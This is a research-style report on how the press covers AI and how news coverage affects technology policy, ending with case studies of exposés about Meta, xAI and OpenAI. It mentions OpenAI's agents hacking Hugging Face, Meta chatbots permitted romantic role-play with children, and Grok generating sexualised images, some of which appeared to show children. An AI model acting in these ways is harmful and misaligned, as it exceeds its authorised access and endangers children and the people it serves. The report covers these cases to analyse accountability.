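Differences between outlets and years explain more of the disagreement. In the same 12 months, 58% of the Journal's articles mainly stressed benefits, twice the Post's 29%. The three newspapers were also publishing less about AI in those months than in 2019. Coverage surged in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, so a study of that year might have found much more hype in the same newspapers. But *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thematic analysis of American coverage, describes a shift from early optimism to a more mixed picture,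 with fears about jobs, disinformation and human survival.

None of these researchers reports how often articles frame AI as a race, so the complaint that journalists do this rests mostly on examples, though examples are easy to find.

### Corporate capture in 100 news stories

News articles can also serve as evidence of what companies do. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news stories for signs of corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies instead of the public. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances of them. Trinity College Dublin led the research, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trinity research warns of Big AI's threat to rule of law* (2026).

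Of the 100 stories, 75 were Reuters articles published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a collection of articles about regulation and capture that the researchers had chosen themselves. Those 25 stories supplied 79 of the 249 instances, so the total is a poor measure of how common capture is in AI news generally.

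The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* found that one of the most common patterns was "narrative capture", which means trying to influence officials by controlling the story people tell about AI. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles it examined, and complaints about red tape in 15. The next most common narrative was national interest, which includes warnings about falling behind in "the AI race".

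This is evidence about lobbying and does not measure bias in the news. If an executive tells Reuters that a new law would let China win, the story can count as an instance of capture even if the claim is refuted in the next paragraph. The researchers chose Reuters because an analysis of news sites had rated it the most reliable.

The classification also involved a lot of judgement, because an official who sincerely believes that a rule would harm innovation may look much like one who has adopted the industry's view. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

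### Does race coverage speed up the race?

Some critics argue that race coverage makes companies and governments race harder. The argument draws on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, who considered the risks of talking about a race as well as those of an actual one. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely. Their paper is about rhetoric in general. To blame the press in particular, the argument needs three premises:

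1. News coverage makes rivals seem closer than they are.
2. The leaders of labs and governments believe it.
3. They respond by cutting safety work or resisting regulation.

To test the first premise, researchers would have to compare the gap between rivals in news stories with the gap in independent tests, and none of the content analyses above does this. A story could mislead, for example, by giving DeepSeek's $294,000 training cost for R1 without mentioning the base model, which would make the company look more efficient than it was. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, made an early complaint that mainstream media wrongly expected a face-off between the United States and China when many countries would compete. But reports that the rivals are close are sometimes accurate.

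Leaders talk as if they believe in the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing, said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

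None of this shows that politicians got the idea from the news. They also have intelligence briefings and lobbyists, and Vicsek and colleagues note that audiences rarely just adopt the frames they read. The influence can also run the other way, with officials supplying the race frame to reporters. For example, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two Axios journalists who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's top officials "came back to China".

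The third premise has the best support. The Financial Times' sources blamed competitive pressure for OpenAI's shortened safety tests, and some OpenAI staff made a similar complaint about its security. Rendall and colleagues expect a contest between the United States and China to set off a similar race to the bottom. But OpenAI's managers would have known about competing products without news coverage, so these cases show the effects of competition but not whether coverage adds to them.

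Coverage probably influences a lab most when it reports something the lab doesn't already know, such as a rival's plans. The clearest example is The Information's story about Astra's design. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI feared the story would set off a race towards models that people cannot monitor, since rivals might copy the design if they thought it had given OpenAI an advantage. There is no public evidence that any lab changed its plans because of the story. The headline was about security concerns, which complicates the argument against framing AI development as a race. If Pachocki was right, a safety story can also speed up the race, even if reporters avoid the language of sport.

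Reporters can argue that they did not invent the race. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Ignoring such statements from a chief executive would leave readers less informed. The labs are more reluctant to call their rivalry with one another a race, but reporters can see it in their release dates.

This is a good defence of stories about competition between companies, but a weaker one of stories about a race between countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper and has since argued that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction and partly remains one. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the real race is among mostly American companies, and that many who promote the idea of a race with China stand to gain from it through investment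 or lighter regulation. A reporter who quotes them should therefore tell readers what they stand to gain and whether China is in fact racing.

China announced years ago that it aimed to lead the world in AI, but Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They fear that American efforts to win could provoke China into racing. If they are right, a newspaper could wrongly report that China is racing, and American leaders could respond in ways that help push China into doing so.

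## What research shows about press influence on technology policy

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues the public or officials treat as important. Political scientists have studied it for more than 50 years, mostly in areas other than AI. They know a fair amount about how coverage affects what people talk about, but much less about how often it changes the law.

### Four kinds of influence

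Press coverage can influence what people discuss, what they want, what officials attend to and what becomes law. In the table's invented example, a newspaper reports that a lab cut a safety test short.

| Influence on | What might follow the story | How researchers could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| What people discuss | More people post about AI safety | Counts of social media posts |
| What people want | More voters want the law to require testing | Surveys and experiments |
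| What officials attend to | A senator questions the lab's chief executive | Records of hearings, speeches and parliamentary questions |
| What becomes law | A legislature sets a minimum testing period | The final law, compared with earlier drafts |

The press can have one of these effects without the others. People can argue about the test for a week without changing their minds, and a senator can hold a hearing that leads to no bill.

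Political scientists distinguish what people want on an issue from how much they care about it, which they call the issue's salience. A voter may have favoured strict AI laws for years without letting that affect her vote. If a news story makes her care more, politicians have a reason to act even though her opinion hasn't changed.

### Why correlation misleads

The study that gave agenda-setting its name shows why press influence is hard to prove. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with local and national news coverage. The voters' ranking of issues matched the ranking in the news almost perfectly. The press may have persuaded voters that these issues were important, but editors also choose subjects that interest their readers, and editors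 and voters were living through the same events.

The same problem arises with AI. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, reporters covered the hack and Senator Josh Hawley complained about how much OpenAI had left out of its account. Counts of articles and senators' statements would both rise, even if the senators had learned everything from OpenAI's own disclosure.

Officials also supply news to reporters. In April 2010 Republican senators were blocking the Dodd–Frank bill, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Senator Carl Levin then questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about internal emails, including one that called an investment the bank had sold to clients a "shitty deal". Within days, the Republicans stopped blocking the bill. Culpepper and Lee point out in *The Art of the Shitty Deal* that the hearings gave American media a clear story line. The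 coverage may have been essential, but a senator with the power to subpoena documents had produced the story. The government had also sued Goldman for fraud 11 days before the hearing, so the hearing was not the only new pressure on the senators.

In 1983 Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues published a study of an NBC television report on fraud in home health care. They found that the report made both the public and policymakers consider the problem more important. But they attributed the policy changes that followed to collaboration between the journalists and government staff, not to public pressure.

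To isolate the effect of news, researchers look for coverage that varies for reasons unrelated to the issue. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg did this with about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other major news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't affect how badly disaster victims need help, so the coverage probably influenced officials' decisions. The finding may not apply as well to AI laws, because they have to pass a legislature, while a few officials can approve disaster relief quickly.

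### A randomised experiment with 48 outlets

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, went further and persuaded newsrooms to let chance decide when they published. They recruited 48 mostly small outlets. Some only helped with trial runs, and 33 took part in the main experiment, including The Nation, The Progressive and Ms. Magazine. Each round worked like this:

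1. The researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs.
2. Two to five outlets volunteered, agreed on a subject within that area and wrote roughly one article each.
3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected little other news about the subject.
4. They flipped a coin to decide in which of the two weeks the outlets would publish.
5. They compared how many Twitter posts people wrote about the whole policy area in each week.

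The researchers ran 35 rounds between October 2014 and March 2016. Because a coin flip determined the week, outside events and politicians' plans could not systematically explain a difference between the two weeks.

Over six days, the articles led to extra posts about the policy area equal to about 62.7% of the posts on one ordinary day. If people normally write 100 posts a day about immigration, they wrote about 63 more than the 600 expected over those six days, an average increase of about 10.4% a day. Discussion rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect had roughly disappeared by the sixth.

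The articles added 13,166 posts in total, compared with a normal volume of about 21,000 a day. The Harvard Gazette reported only that discussion rose "by more than 62 percent", which a reader could easily take to mean 62% every day.

An extra 10% is still a lot for about three articles in small publications. But the estimate is imprecise. King and colleagues say a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to twice the estimate, with values near the middle most likely. They also deliberately chose quiet weeks, so the effect may be different when a big story dominates the news.

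The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, if the articles prompted more supporters than opponents of that position to post. Suppose 50 of 100 posts support more immigration, and an article prompts ten more people to post, seven of them supporters. Support rises from 50% to about 52%.

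None of the 11 policy areas was technology, and the experiment did not test whether officials noticed the extra posts. It did show that even small outlets can get people talking about a public issue. This matters for AI reporting because specialist outlets publish many of the exclusives.

### True and false news at Focus Online

Anand, Gary King and colleagues later recruited more than 15,000 readers of Focus Online, a large German news site, for *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (2025). They showed each reader a copy of the site's homepage with one item changed. For example, some readers saw a true report that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, while others saw a false report that it had risen. The researchers corrected the false reports immediately afterwards.

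The news had a large effect on readers' beliefs. Of those who saw the true report, 68.5% said crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one, a gap of 33 points. The gap was still 24 points when the researchers presented the same reports as sponsored content from an invented website. Reports about unemployment, renewable energy and the pay gap between men and women produced the same pattern. None of the reports had a detectable effect on readers' political attitudes or the policies they wanted.

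The two sets of experiments are compatible. In 2017, King and colleagues compared publishing articles with not publishing them and counted public posts. At Focus Online, the researchers compared true news with false news and asked readers privately what they thought. People can talk more about immigration without changing their views on it. Anand and colleagues themselves cite the 2017 result as evidence that small outlets strongly influence national conversation.

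The 2025 experiments were also a weak test of persuasion. Readers saw only a short item and answered questions as soon as they tried to move on. Some of the policy questions had little to do with the news. After a report that crime was falling, for instance, researchers asked readers whether they would allow facial recognition surveillance in public places, which readers might support or oppose for other reasons.

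Readers of a news story about a shortened safety test would therefore probably learn that the lab had shortened it, but it is less certain that they would then want a law against it.

### Experiments with corporate scandals

Stories about corporate wrongdoing seem to change the policies people want. For *Banklash* (2024), Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. In 2020, they gave some of them news coverage of real bank scandals, then asked about financial regulation. Every version of the coverage increased support for regulation across the six countries combined, though results for individual countries varied.

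The researchers repeated the experiment in the third survey with different scandals. The combined result held, and the results in four of the six countries matched those of the second survey. This makes it less likely that the effect came from one unusually shocking story. According to an abstract of an earlier version, Culpepper's *Does Media Coverage of Bank Scandals Increase Preferences for Financial Regulation?*, coverage had the most consistent effect when it connected the scandal to the banks' capture of public officials.

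The experiment closest to the subject of AI concerns Facebook. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that tested the effect of that story on 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Some read an article about the scandal, and the others read a neutral article about an ordinary retailer, such as Office Depot.

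People who read about the scandal wanted stricter regulation of technology companies in all four countries. On a five-point scale, the difference ranged from 0.10 in Britain to 0.32 in the United States. The article had a larger effect on how important the issue was to people personally, raising it by 0.44 points on average. People on the left and right reacted similarly. Readers also said they were more likely to sign a petition, contact a politician or take part in a protest, though this effect was clear only in Germany and the United States.

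Culpepper and his colleagues also report that among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, strong support for regulation rose from 36% before they read it to 50% afterward. Some of that rise may have come from something else, such as other news between the two surveys. The differences between readers of the scandal article and readers of the neutral one are better evidence of the scandal article's effect.

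The researchers attribute nearly all of the article's effect to anger, but the experiment varied the article and not the anger itself. The scandal did make people angrier, but readers also learned new facts, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which could have increased support for regulation on its own.

None of this shows how long the change in opinion lasts. In daily life, people may skip the article, hear the company's reply or forget the story. Even the discussion that small outlets prompted in King's study had faded within a week. A politician deciding whether to spend a year on a bill would need support that lasts longer.

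### Focusing events and latent opinion

In their book *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee use such experiments to explain how a scandal can lead to a law. They treat scandals as focusing events, sudden and widely noticed events that put an issue on the political agenda. Political scientists had mostly applied the term to disasters such as oil spills. Culpepper and colleagues extend it to corporate scandals because these also draw attention to a problem in ways that powerful people struggle to control.

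A focusing event, such as a scandal, can activate latent opinion, the views people would express if something made them pay attention. The political scientist V. O. Key, who introduced the idea, thought this kind of opinion worried governments most because they could not predict it. Most people rarely think about data privacy, for example, so a politician can vote with the technology companies and expect no trouble. When a scandal breaks, everyone learns about the problem at once, and angry voters can see that others are angry too. The politician then has to worry about defending that vote in public.

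Culpepper and Lee think that for public anger to lead to legislation, somebody also has to have a proposal ready and keep pushing it, often for years. They call such people policy entrepreneurs.

They expect scandals to work best on "hard" issues, which most voters know they don't understand. In the United States, climate change had become an "easy" issue by 2015, meaning people already knew which side they were on. That year Inside Climate News revealed that scientists at the oil company Exxon had accurately modelled global warming since the late 1970s, while the company spent decades casting doubt on climate science. The story had no visible effect on American climate policy.

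The 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX fits the theory less well. Few people understood cryptocurrency, so the theory would predict strong demand for regulation, but Americans disagreed about what the scandal meant. According to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), Culpepper and Lee found that 31% of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14% of Republicans. Left-leaning media tended to blame weak regulation, while right-leaning media emphasised the dishonesty of FTX's founder, a prominent donor to the Democrats. An AI scandal could divide people in the same way, especially if the lab's chief executive were close to one party.

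Lee told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that if researchers pooled every scandal, the average effect "might not be that big and it might not be that positive". The book examines what scandals can achieve rather than what they usually achieve, so the successes it describes don't show how likely the next scandal is to produce a law. Prospect's reviewer also doubts that scandals still work as they once did, because the best examples are about a decade old and media audiences have since become more divided.

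### When coverage moves politicians

In 2011, Peter Van Aelst and Stefaan Walgrave, political scientists at the University of Antwerp, compared two kinds of evidence on how much the media influence politicians. Surveys of politicians and journalists suggested a massive influence, while studies that tracked news and political activity over time usually found a modest one. Politicians may exaggerate because they remember the stories that caused them trouble. But counting speeches and bills could also understate the influence, because it misses cases where a minister quietly drops a plan for fear of bad coverage.

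In a 2006 review, Walgrave and Van Aelst tried to explain why earlier studies of media influence on politics contradicted one another. They argued that influence depends on the issue, the kind of coverage and the political situation, and that researchers had often measured different things. The media more easily affect symbolic politics, such as speeches and parliamentary questions, than laws and budgets. A member of parliament can easily ask about a headline the day it appears, whereas passing a law takes months and provokes opposition.

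Research on Belgium in the 1990s by Walgrave, Stuart Soroka and Michiel Nuytemans found that the media had somewhat more influence on parliament than on the government, and more on crime and the environment than on most other issues. Opposition politicians have a particular reason to use bad news, since they can blame the government for it.

A hearing about an AI lab is weak evidence that the law will change. Holding one is among the easiest ways for politicians to look as if they are responding. A hearing can still matter for accountability, because the lab's executives may have to answer questions in public.

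### Rule changes at Facebook, Twitter and YouTube

Companies can respond to bad press by changing their own rules, without waiting for a law. A team of political scientists and communication researchers tested whether Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had done this. They collected 19,560 articles about the platforms, published by 26 English-language outlets between 2005 and 2021, and trained software to identify the negative ones, about a third of the total. They then compared the dates of the coverage with those of 252 changes to the platforms' privacy policies, terms of service and, for Facebook and Twitter, community guidelines.

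Negative coverage tended to come before platforms' rule changes. Each one-unit increase in the researchers' measure of negative coverage since a platform's last change was associated with a 6% higher chance of another change. If a platform had a 5% chance of changing its rules in a given week, a one-unit increase would correspond to a chance of about 5.3%. The association was strongest in the first three months after the previous change. It was no stronger for negative articles about the platforms' rules and strategy than for negative articles in general.

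The researchers checked whether rule changes caused the negative coverage instead, and found no sign of it in the four weeks after a change. But a scandal could cause both the coverage and the rule change. If a platform mishandles users' data, reporters will write about it, but advertisers and employees will also object, and the company might change its rules even if no article appeared.

Some other results are also hard to explain. More coverage of government action against a platform was associated with fewer rule changes, although one would expect the threat of regulation to make companies more careful. Negative, regulatory and total coverage all grow with the time since the last rule change, so the statistical model may not have separated their effects properly.

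The researchers also did not examine the content of the changes. A company that rewrites its privacy policy after a scandal may protect users better or only protect itself from lawsuits. The same caution applies to an AI lab that revises its safety framework after bad press. The researchers say their results can't prove that coverage caused the changes.

### The Snowden disclosures and Europe's privacy law

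The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is one of the strongest cases for press influence on technology policy. It was already before the European Parliament in June 2013, when The Guardian and The Washington Post began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed how much personal data the agency was obtaining, some of it from large technology companies.

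| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2012 | The European Commission proposes the GDPR. |
| 2 June 2013 | Jan Philipp Albrecht, who is steering the bill through Parliament, says it has attracted more than 3,000 amendments, mostly from Silicon Valley companies. |
| 6 June 2013 | Newspapers begin publishing the Snowden stories. |
| March 2014 | Parliament approves a strict version, with only ten votes against. |
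| June 2015 | National governments agree on their own version. |
| April 2016 | The EU adopts the final law, which takes effect in May 2018. |

Culpepper told Grossmann that lobbyists were successfully "amending the bill to death" until the disclosures changed European opinion at just the right time. Viviane Reding, the commissioner who had proposed the law, promoted it as Europe's answer to the scandal.

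The history of one GDPR clause suggests that the Snowden stories made a difference, which timing alone can't prove. An early draft of the law restricted companies from handing Europeans' data to foreign authorities. The Commission removed that provision before publishing its proposal, after lobbying by the American government. Parliament put a version back in the autumn of 2013, and a weaker one survives in the final law. The clause addressed the practice that Snowden had exposed, so its return is hard to explain without his leaks.

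It is less clear that the disclosures saved the whole law. The Commission had proposed it almost 18 months earlier, and Albrecht was arguing for a stricter version before Snowden became known. Even with thousands of amendments, the bill might have passed in some form without the disclosures. The national governments also took another two years to agree on their position, and by then the first shock had faded. Most plausibly, the disclosures made the law stronger and perhaps more likely to pass, but did not create it.

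The United States received the same news but passed no comparable privacy law. Culpepper told Grossmann this was because the Obama administration did not have a bill ready. By the time it produced one, Culpepper said, it had consulted the technology companies so closely that privacy campaigners disliked the result, while the companies did not want a law at all. Congress did limit the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. American politicians thus treated the stories mainly as a scandal about government surveillance, while European politicians also used them to regulate companies.

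The press's contribution is harder to separate from Snowden's. The documents might have caused an outcry even if he had put them online himself. But reporters chose the important ones, explained them and published new stories for months, which probably kept public attention on the issue for longer.

### Cambridge Analytica and California's privacy law

Work on a California privacy law began before the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018. Californians can put a proposed law to a public vote if they gather enough signatures, and a property developer named Alastair Mactaggart had started that process in 2017. The state passed the strictest general privacy law in the United States in June 2018, three months after the story. Judged by those two dates alone, the law looks like an even quicker response than the GDPR.

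He later submitted more than 600,000 signatures, when he needed about 366,000. With that surplus, and enough money to pay signature collectors, he might well have got his proposal onto the ballot without the scandal, which also cannot explain why there was a proposal in the first place.

It probably made the proposal harder to defeat. Facebook had given $200,000 to the campaign against it, but withdrew its support in April 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was testifying to Congress about the scandal. According to Culpepper's interview with Grossmann, state legislators concluded that voters would approve Mactaggart's measure. They preferred to pass a law themselves because they could amend it later. They passed one on 28 June, the last day Mactaggart could withdraw his measure, and he withdrew it.

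Congress faced the same scandal but no ballot measure, and it did not pass a general privacy law, which suggests that the scandal was not enough by itself. There is no equally good comparison for a ballot measure without a scandal. If Cambridge Analytica had never become news, the companies might have spent heavily and defeated the measure, or legislators might have made the same deal to avoid a vote.

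Later events suggest that support for privacy did not depend entirely on fresh outrage. Companies began trying to weaken the law almost immediately, so Mactaggart wrote a second measure that legislators could strengthen but not weaken. About 56% of voters approved it in November 2020, more than two and a half years after the scandal. Culpepper thinks people were still angry, though they may also simply have liked the proposal.

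In both privacy cases, somebody had drafted a law before the newspapers published, and the coverage seems to have changed what happened to it. The press could therefore have more influence on AI policy where a bill, such as the American AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is already under discussion than where reformers would have to start from nothing.

### What is missing for AI legislation

No published study appears to measure the effect of news coverage on AI legislation. The closest research leaves large gaps. King and his colleagues studied public discussion but did not cover technology. The Facebook experiment measured support for regulating "technology companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Google" but included no question about AI. The content analyses of AI news describe the reporting but do not examine how legislators responded to it.

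Research on banks and social media suggests that the press may be well placed to influence AI policy, because AI is technical and many voters have yet to settle on a view. This prediction could fail if AI regulation became as partisan as climate policy, or if voters heard so many warnings that a new one no longer surprised them.

Researchers could test part of the question with the method Eisensee and Strömberg used for disasters. They could collect exposés of AI labs and check whether those published in quiet news weeks led to more official action than those published during an election or a war. Suppose 8 of 20 exposés from quiet weeks led to a legislative hearing within three months, compared with 4 of 20 from busy weeks. That would suggest that attention, and not just the facts in the stories, made a difference.

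This test would have problems too. There are few major exposés, so a difference between 8 and 4 could easily arise by chance. It is also easier to hold a hearing than to pass a law. And editors may save their best stories for a quiet week, which would exaggerate the effect of publishing in one.

To study how the press influences AI laws, researchers would need successive drafts of bills, legislators' correspondence, and interviews with the staff who drafted the bills. They could then check whether a clause appeared soon after a story and addressed the problem it revealed, as the GDPR's clause on foreign access to data did. They would also need to include stories that had no effect on legislation, since studying only successful exposés would exaggerate the press's influence.

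## What changed after major exposés of AI labs

Experiments can show what news coverage does on average, but not whether a particular story changed what a company did. Judging that requires comparing what happened after the story with what would probably have happened without it.

### Four outcomes and four tests

After a damaging story, a lab may explain itself or change a practice, an authority may investigate, and a law or penalty may follow. But a company can apologise and carry on as before, and an investigation can end without a penalty. An explanation alone does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability.

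People who admire a story tend to credit it with whatever happened next. Four tests help to check such claims:

1. Did the outcome come after the story, or at least after the reporter began asking questions?
2. Do official documents, such as letters or court orders, cite the story or repeat details that only the story had revealed?
3. Was the company or authority already working on the matter?
4. Did anything else happen that week that could explain the outcome?

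An official's citation of a story is the best evidence that it prompted an investigation, but it isn't conclusive, because a senator who has long wanted to investigate a company may simply cite the latest headline. If officials were already working on the issue before the story ran, the story is less likely to have prompted the investigation, but it could still have sped it up or widened it.

### Meta's chatbot rules

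On 14 August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the article, which was part of the two reporters' prize-winning work.

Meta changed the rules before the story came out. It told Reuters that it had removed those passages after receiving the agency's questions earlier that month. Because the company itself made the connection, this is unusually good evidence that a reporter's questions can cause a change before the article is published.

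Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, but that doesn't explain why so many departments had approved them. Meta left other passages that Reuters had questioned unchanged and declined to provide the revised rules, so outsiders could not check what they now permitted. Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots to stop discussing self-harm, eating disorders or sexual content with teenagers, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*.

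The Senate inquiry began the day after Reuters published its story. In a letter reproduced in his office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", the document Reuters had described, and records showing who had decided to revise it and why. He probably could not have asked for the document by name without the story. Hawley was already a critic of Meta and had recently led a hearing on its dealings with China, but the story gave him something specific to investigate. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) announced similar demands to other companies a month later. BABL AI reports that Mark Zuckerberg declined to testify and that Meta handed over some material.

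Another senator, Edward Markey, had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, long before the Reuters story. A later letter from Markey's office cites both the story and his 2023 letter.

On 25 August the attorneys general of 44 states and territories wrote to Meta and a dozen other AI businesses (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They quoted the rule on romantic role-play, citing Reuters' investigation in a footnote, and warned that companies that knowingly harm children "will answer for it". In the same footnote they listed other Reuters findings, including permission to write statements demeaning people for their race, but deferred discussing them.

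Many of the same officials had already written to Meta in May about chatbots that exposed children to sexual content. That letter, posted by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), was a response to "recently reported uses" of Meta's AI. The Wall Street Journal had by then reported that the chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with teenagers. Reuters therefore shares the credit for the officials' scrutiny of Meta with earlier press coverage.

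Meta has since faced large penalties, though in a case that began before the story. New Mexico sued the company after a 2023 undercover operation in which investigators posed as users younger than 14, according to TechCentral's *Jury finds Meta enabled child exploitation*. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and fined Meta $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and follow safety rules for five years (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*).

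One of those rules may be partly a result of Reuters' reporting. The judge ordered Meta to stop children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. The undercover operation had dealt with explicit material and adult predators, so it does not explain a rule about chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had also signed the letter that cited Reuters' investigation. But Hay and colleagues, who write for Reuters, mention the investigation without saying that the judge relied on it. Meta said it would appeal.

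Meta later agreed to pay up to $16.68 billion to settle claims by a large group of states, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Meta reaches $16.68B settlement over social media harms to children*. The claims were about addictive design, misleading statements about safety and the collection of children's data.

New laws on chatbots and children have too many possible causes for anyone to credit a single article. Two months after the Reuters story, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban minors from using companion chatbots. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, and in late May it was awaiting a vote by the full Senate. In *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, Nhando (2026) attributes the push for legislation largely to bereaved parents. One of them, Megan Garcia, had sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's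 suicide and testified to the Senate in September 2025.

New York enacted its own chatbot restrictions in October 2026, including a ban on sexually explicit messages to children. The Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that the governor signed them during her re-election campaign, as warnings about AI's risk to humanity were growing.

### The search of X's offices

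On 2 February 2026 the Washington Post described how Elon Musk's xAI came to allow sexual material on its chatbot, Grok. The reporters, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X, and obtained internal documents. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that X's safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

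French investigators searched offices in Paris the next day. AIWI lists the search among the story's results, saying that police "raided xAI offices", but the investigation was already more than a year old.

Prosecutors had opened the investigation in January 2025 after a French lawmaker complained of biased algorithms on X, according to *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (Corbet, 2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France prosecutors investigate X over algorithm manipulation and Grok generated harmful content* records that they widened it in November 2025 to cover Holocaust denial by Grok, and again in January 2026 to cover sexual deepfakes. The offices they searched were X's. AIWI's mistake is understandable, since xAI had bought X in 2025, but the investigation had started with the social network, not the chatbot. The European police agency Europol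 was also supporting the French authorities, who are unlikely to have arranged the search overnight because of an American newspaper article.

AIWI also credits an earlier story, Business Insider's September 2025 report on requests for child abuse material, with triggering a criminal investigation in France, but that investigation had already been open for eight months when the report came out.

Siddiqui and colleagues reported that California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission were also investigating before the Post's article appeared. Grok had been posting sexualised images publicly, so regulators had plenty of evidence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million such images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X had also announced restrictions on these images in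 January, before the article was published.

The Post added evidence of what managers had been told. That could help a prosecutor show that a company knew about a problem and did nothing. AIWI says the story "provided key evidence in regulatory probes", but it doesn't name an authority that used it. Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's questions. In April the French prosecutors said they would continue even if the people they had summoned for interviews didn't attend, the German broadcaster DW reported. X denied wrongdoing and called the search "politicized".

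### OpenAI's shortened safety tests

The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarises the report, in which testers said they sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The difference matters, according to AIWI's summary, because testers had once found dangerous capabilities only after two months of work.

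Four days later, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests its models for severe risks. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson referred it to the new framework. This response offered some explanation, but it didn't say why testers had so little time or promise them more.

The framework is weak evidence that the story changed anything. OpenAI could hardly have rewritten such a document in four days, so it must already have been working on it. The new version also did little to address the testers' complaint that competition was rushing their work. It set no minimum testing period, and it formally allowed OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

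OpenAI may have lengthened its tests later without announcing it, and outsiders would struggle to find out. A former employee told Obsolete that even while working at OpenAI, they "could never really tell what we had promised", or whether the company had done it.

AIWI says the story led to scrutiny in Congress but identifies no hearing or letter. California's SB 53 became law five months after the story, but the law does not specify how long a test must last, so nothing in its text suggests that legislators were responding to this story.

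### OpenAI's economic research

WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms. At least two researchers had left. According to AIWI, one of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote when he left that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

AIWI looks for consequences, but the only one it lists is more publicity. It says other outlets picked up the story, which "added to the narrative" that OpenAI was suppressing inconvenient findings. It mentions no change in OpenAI's publication policy, no official inquiry and no penalty.

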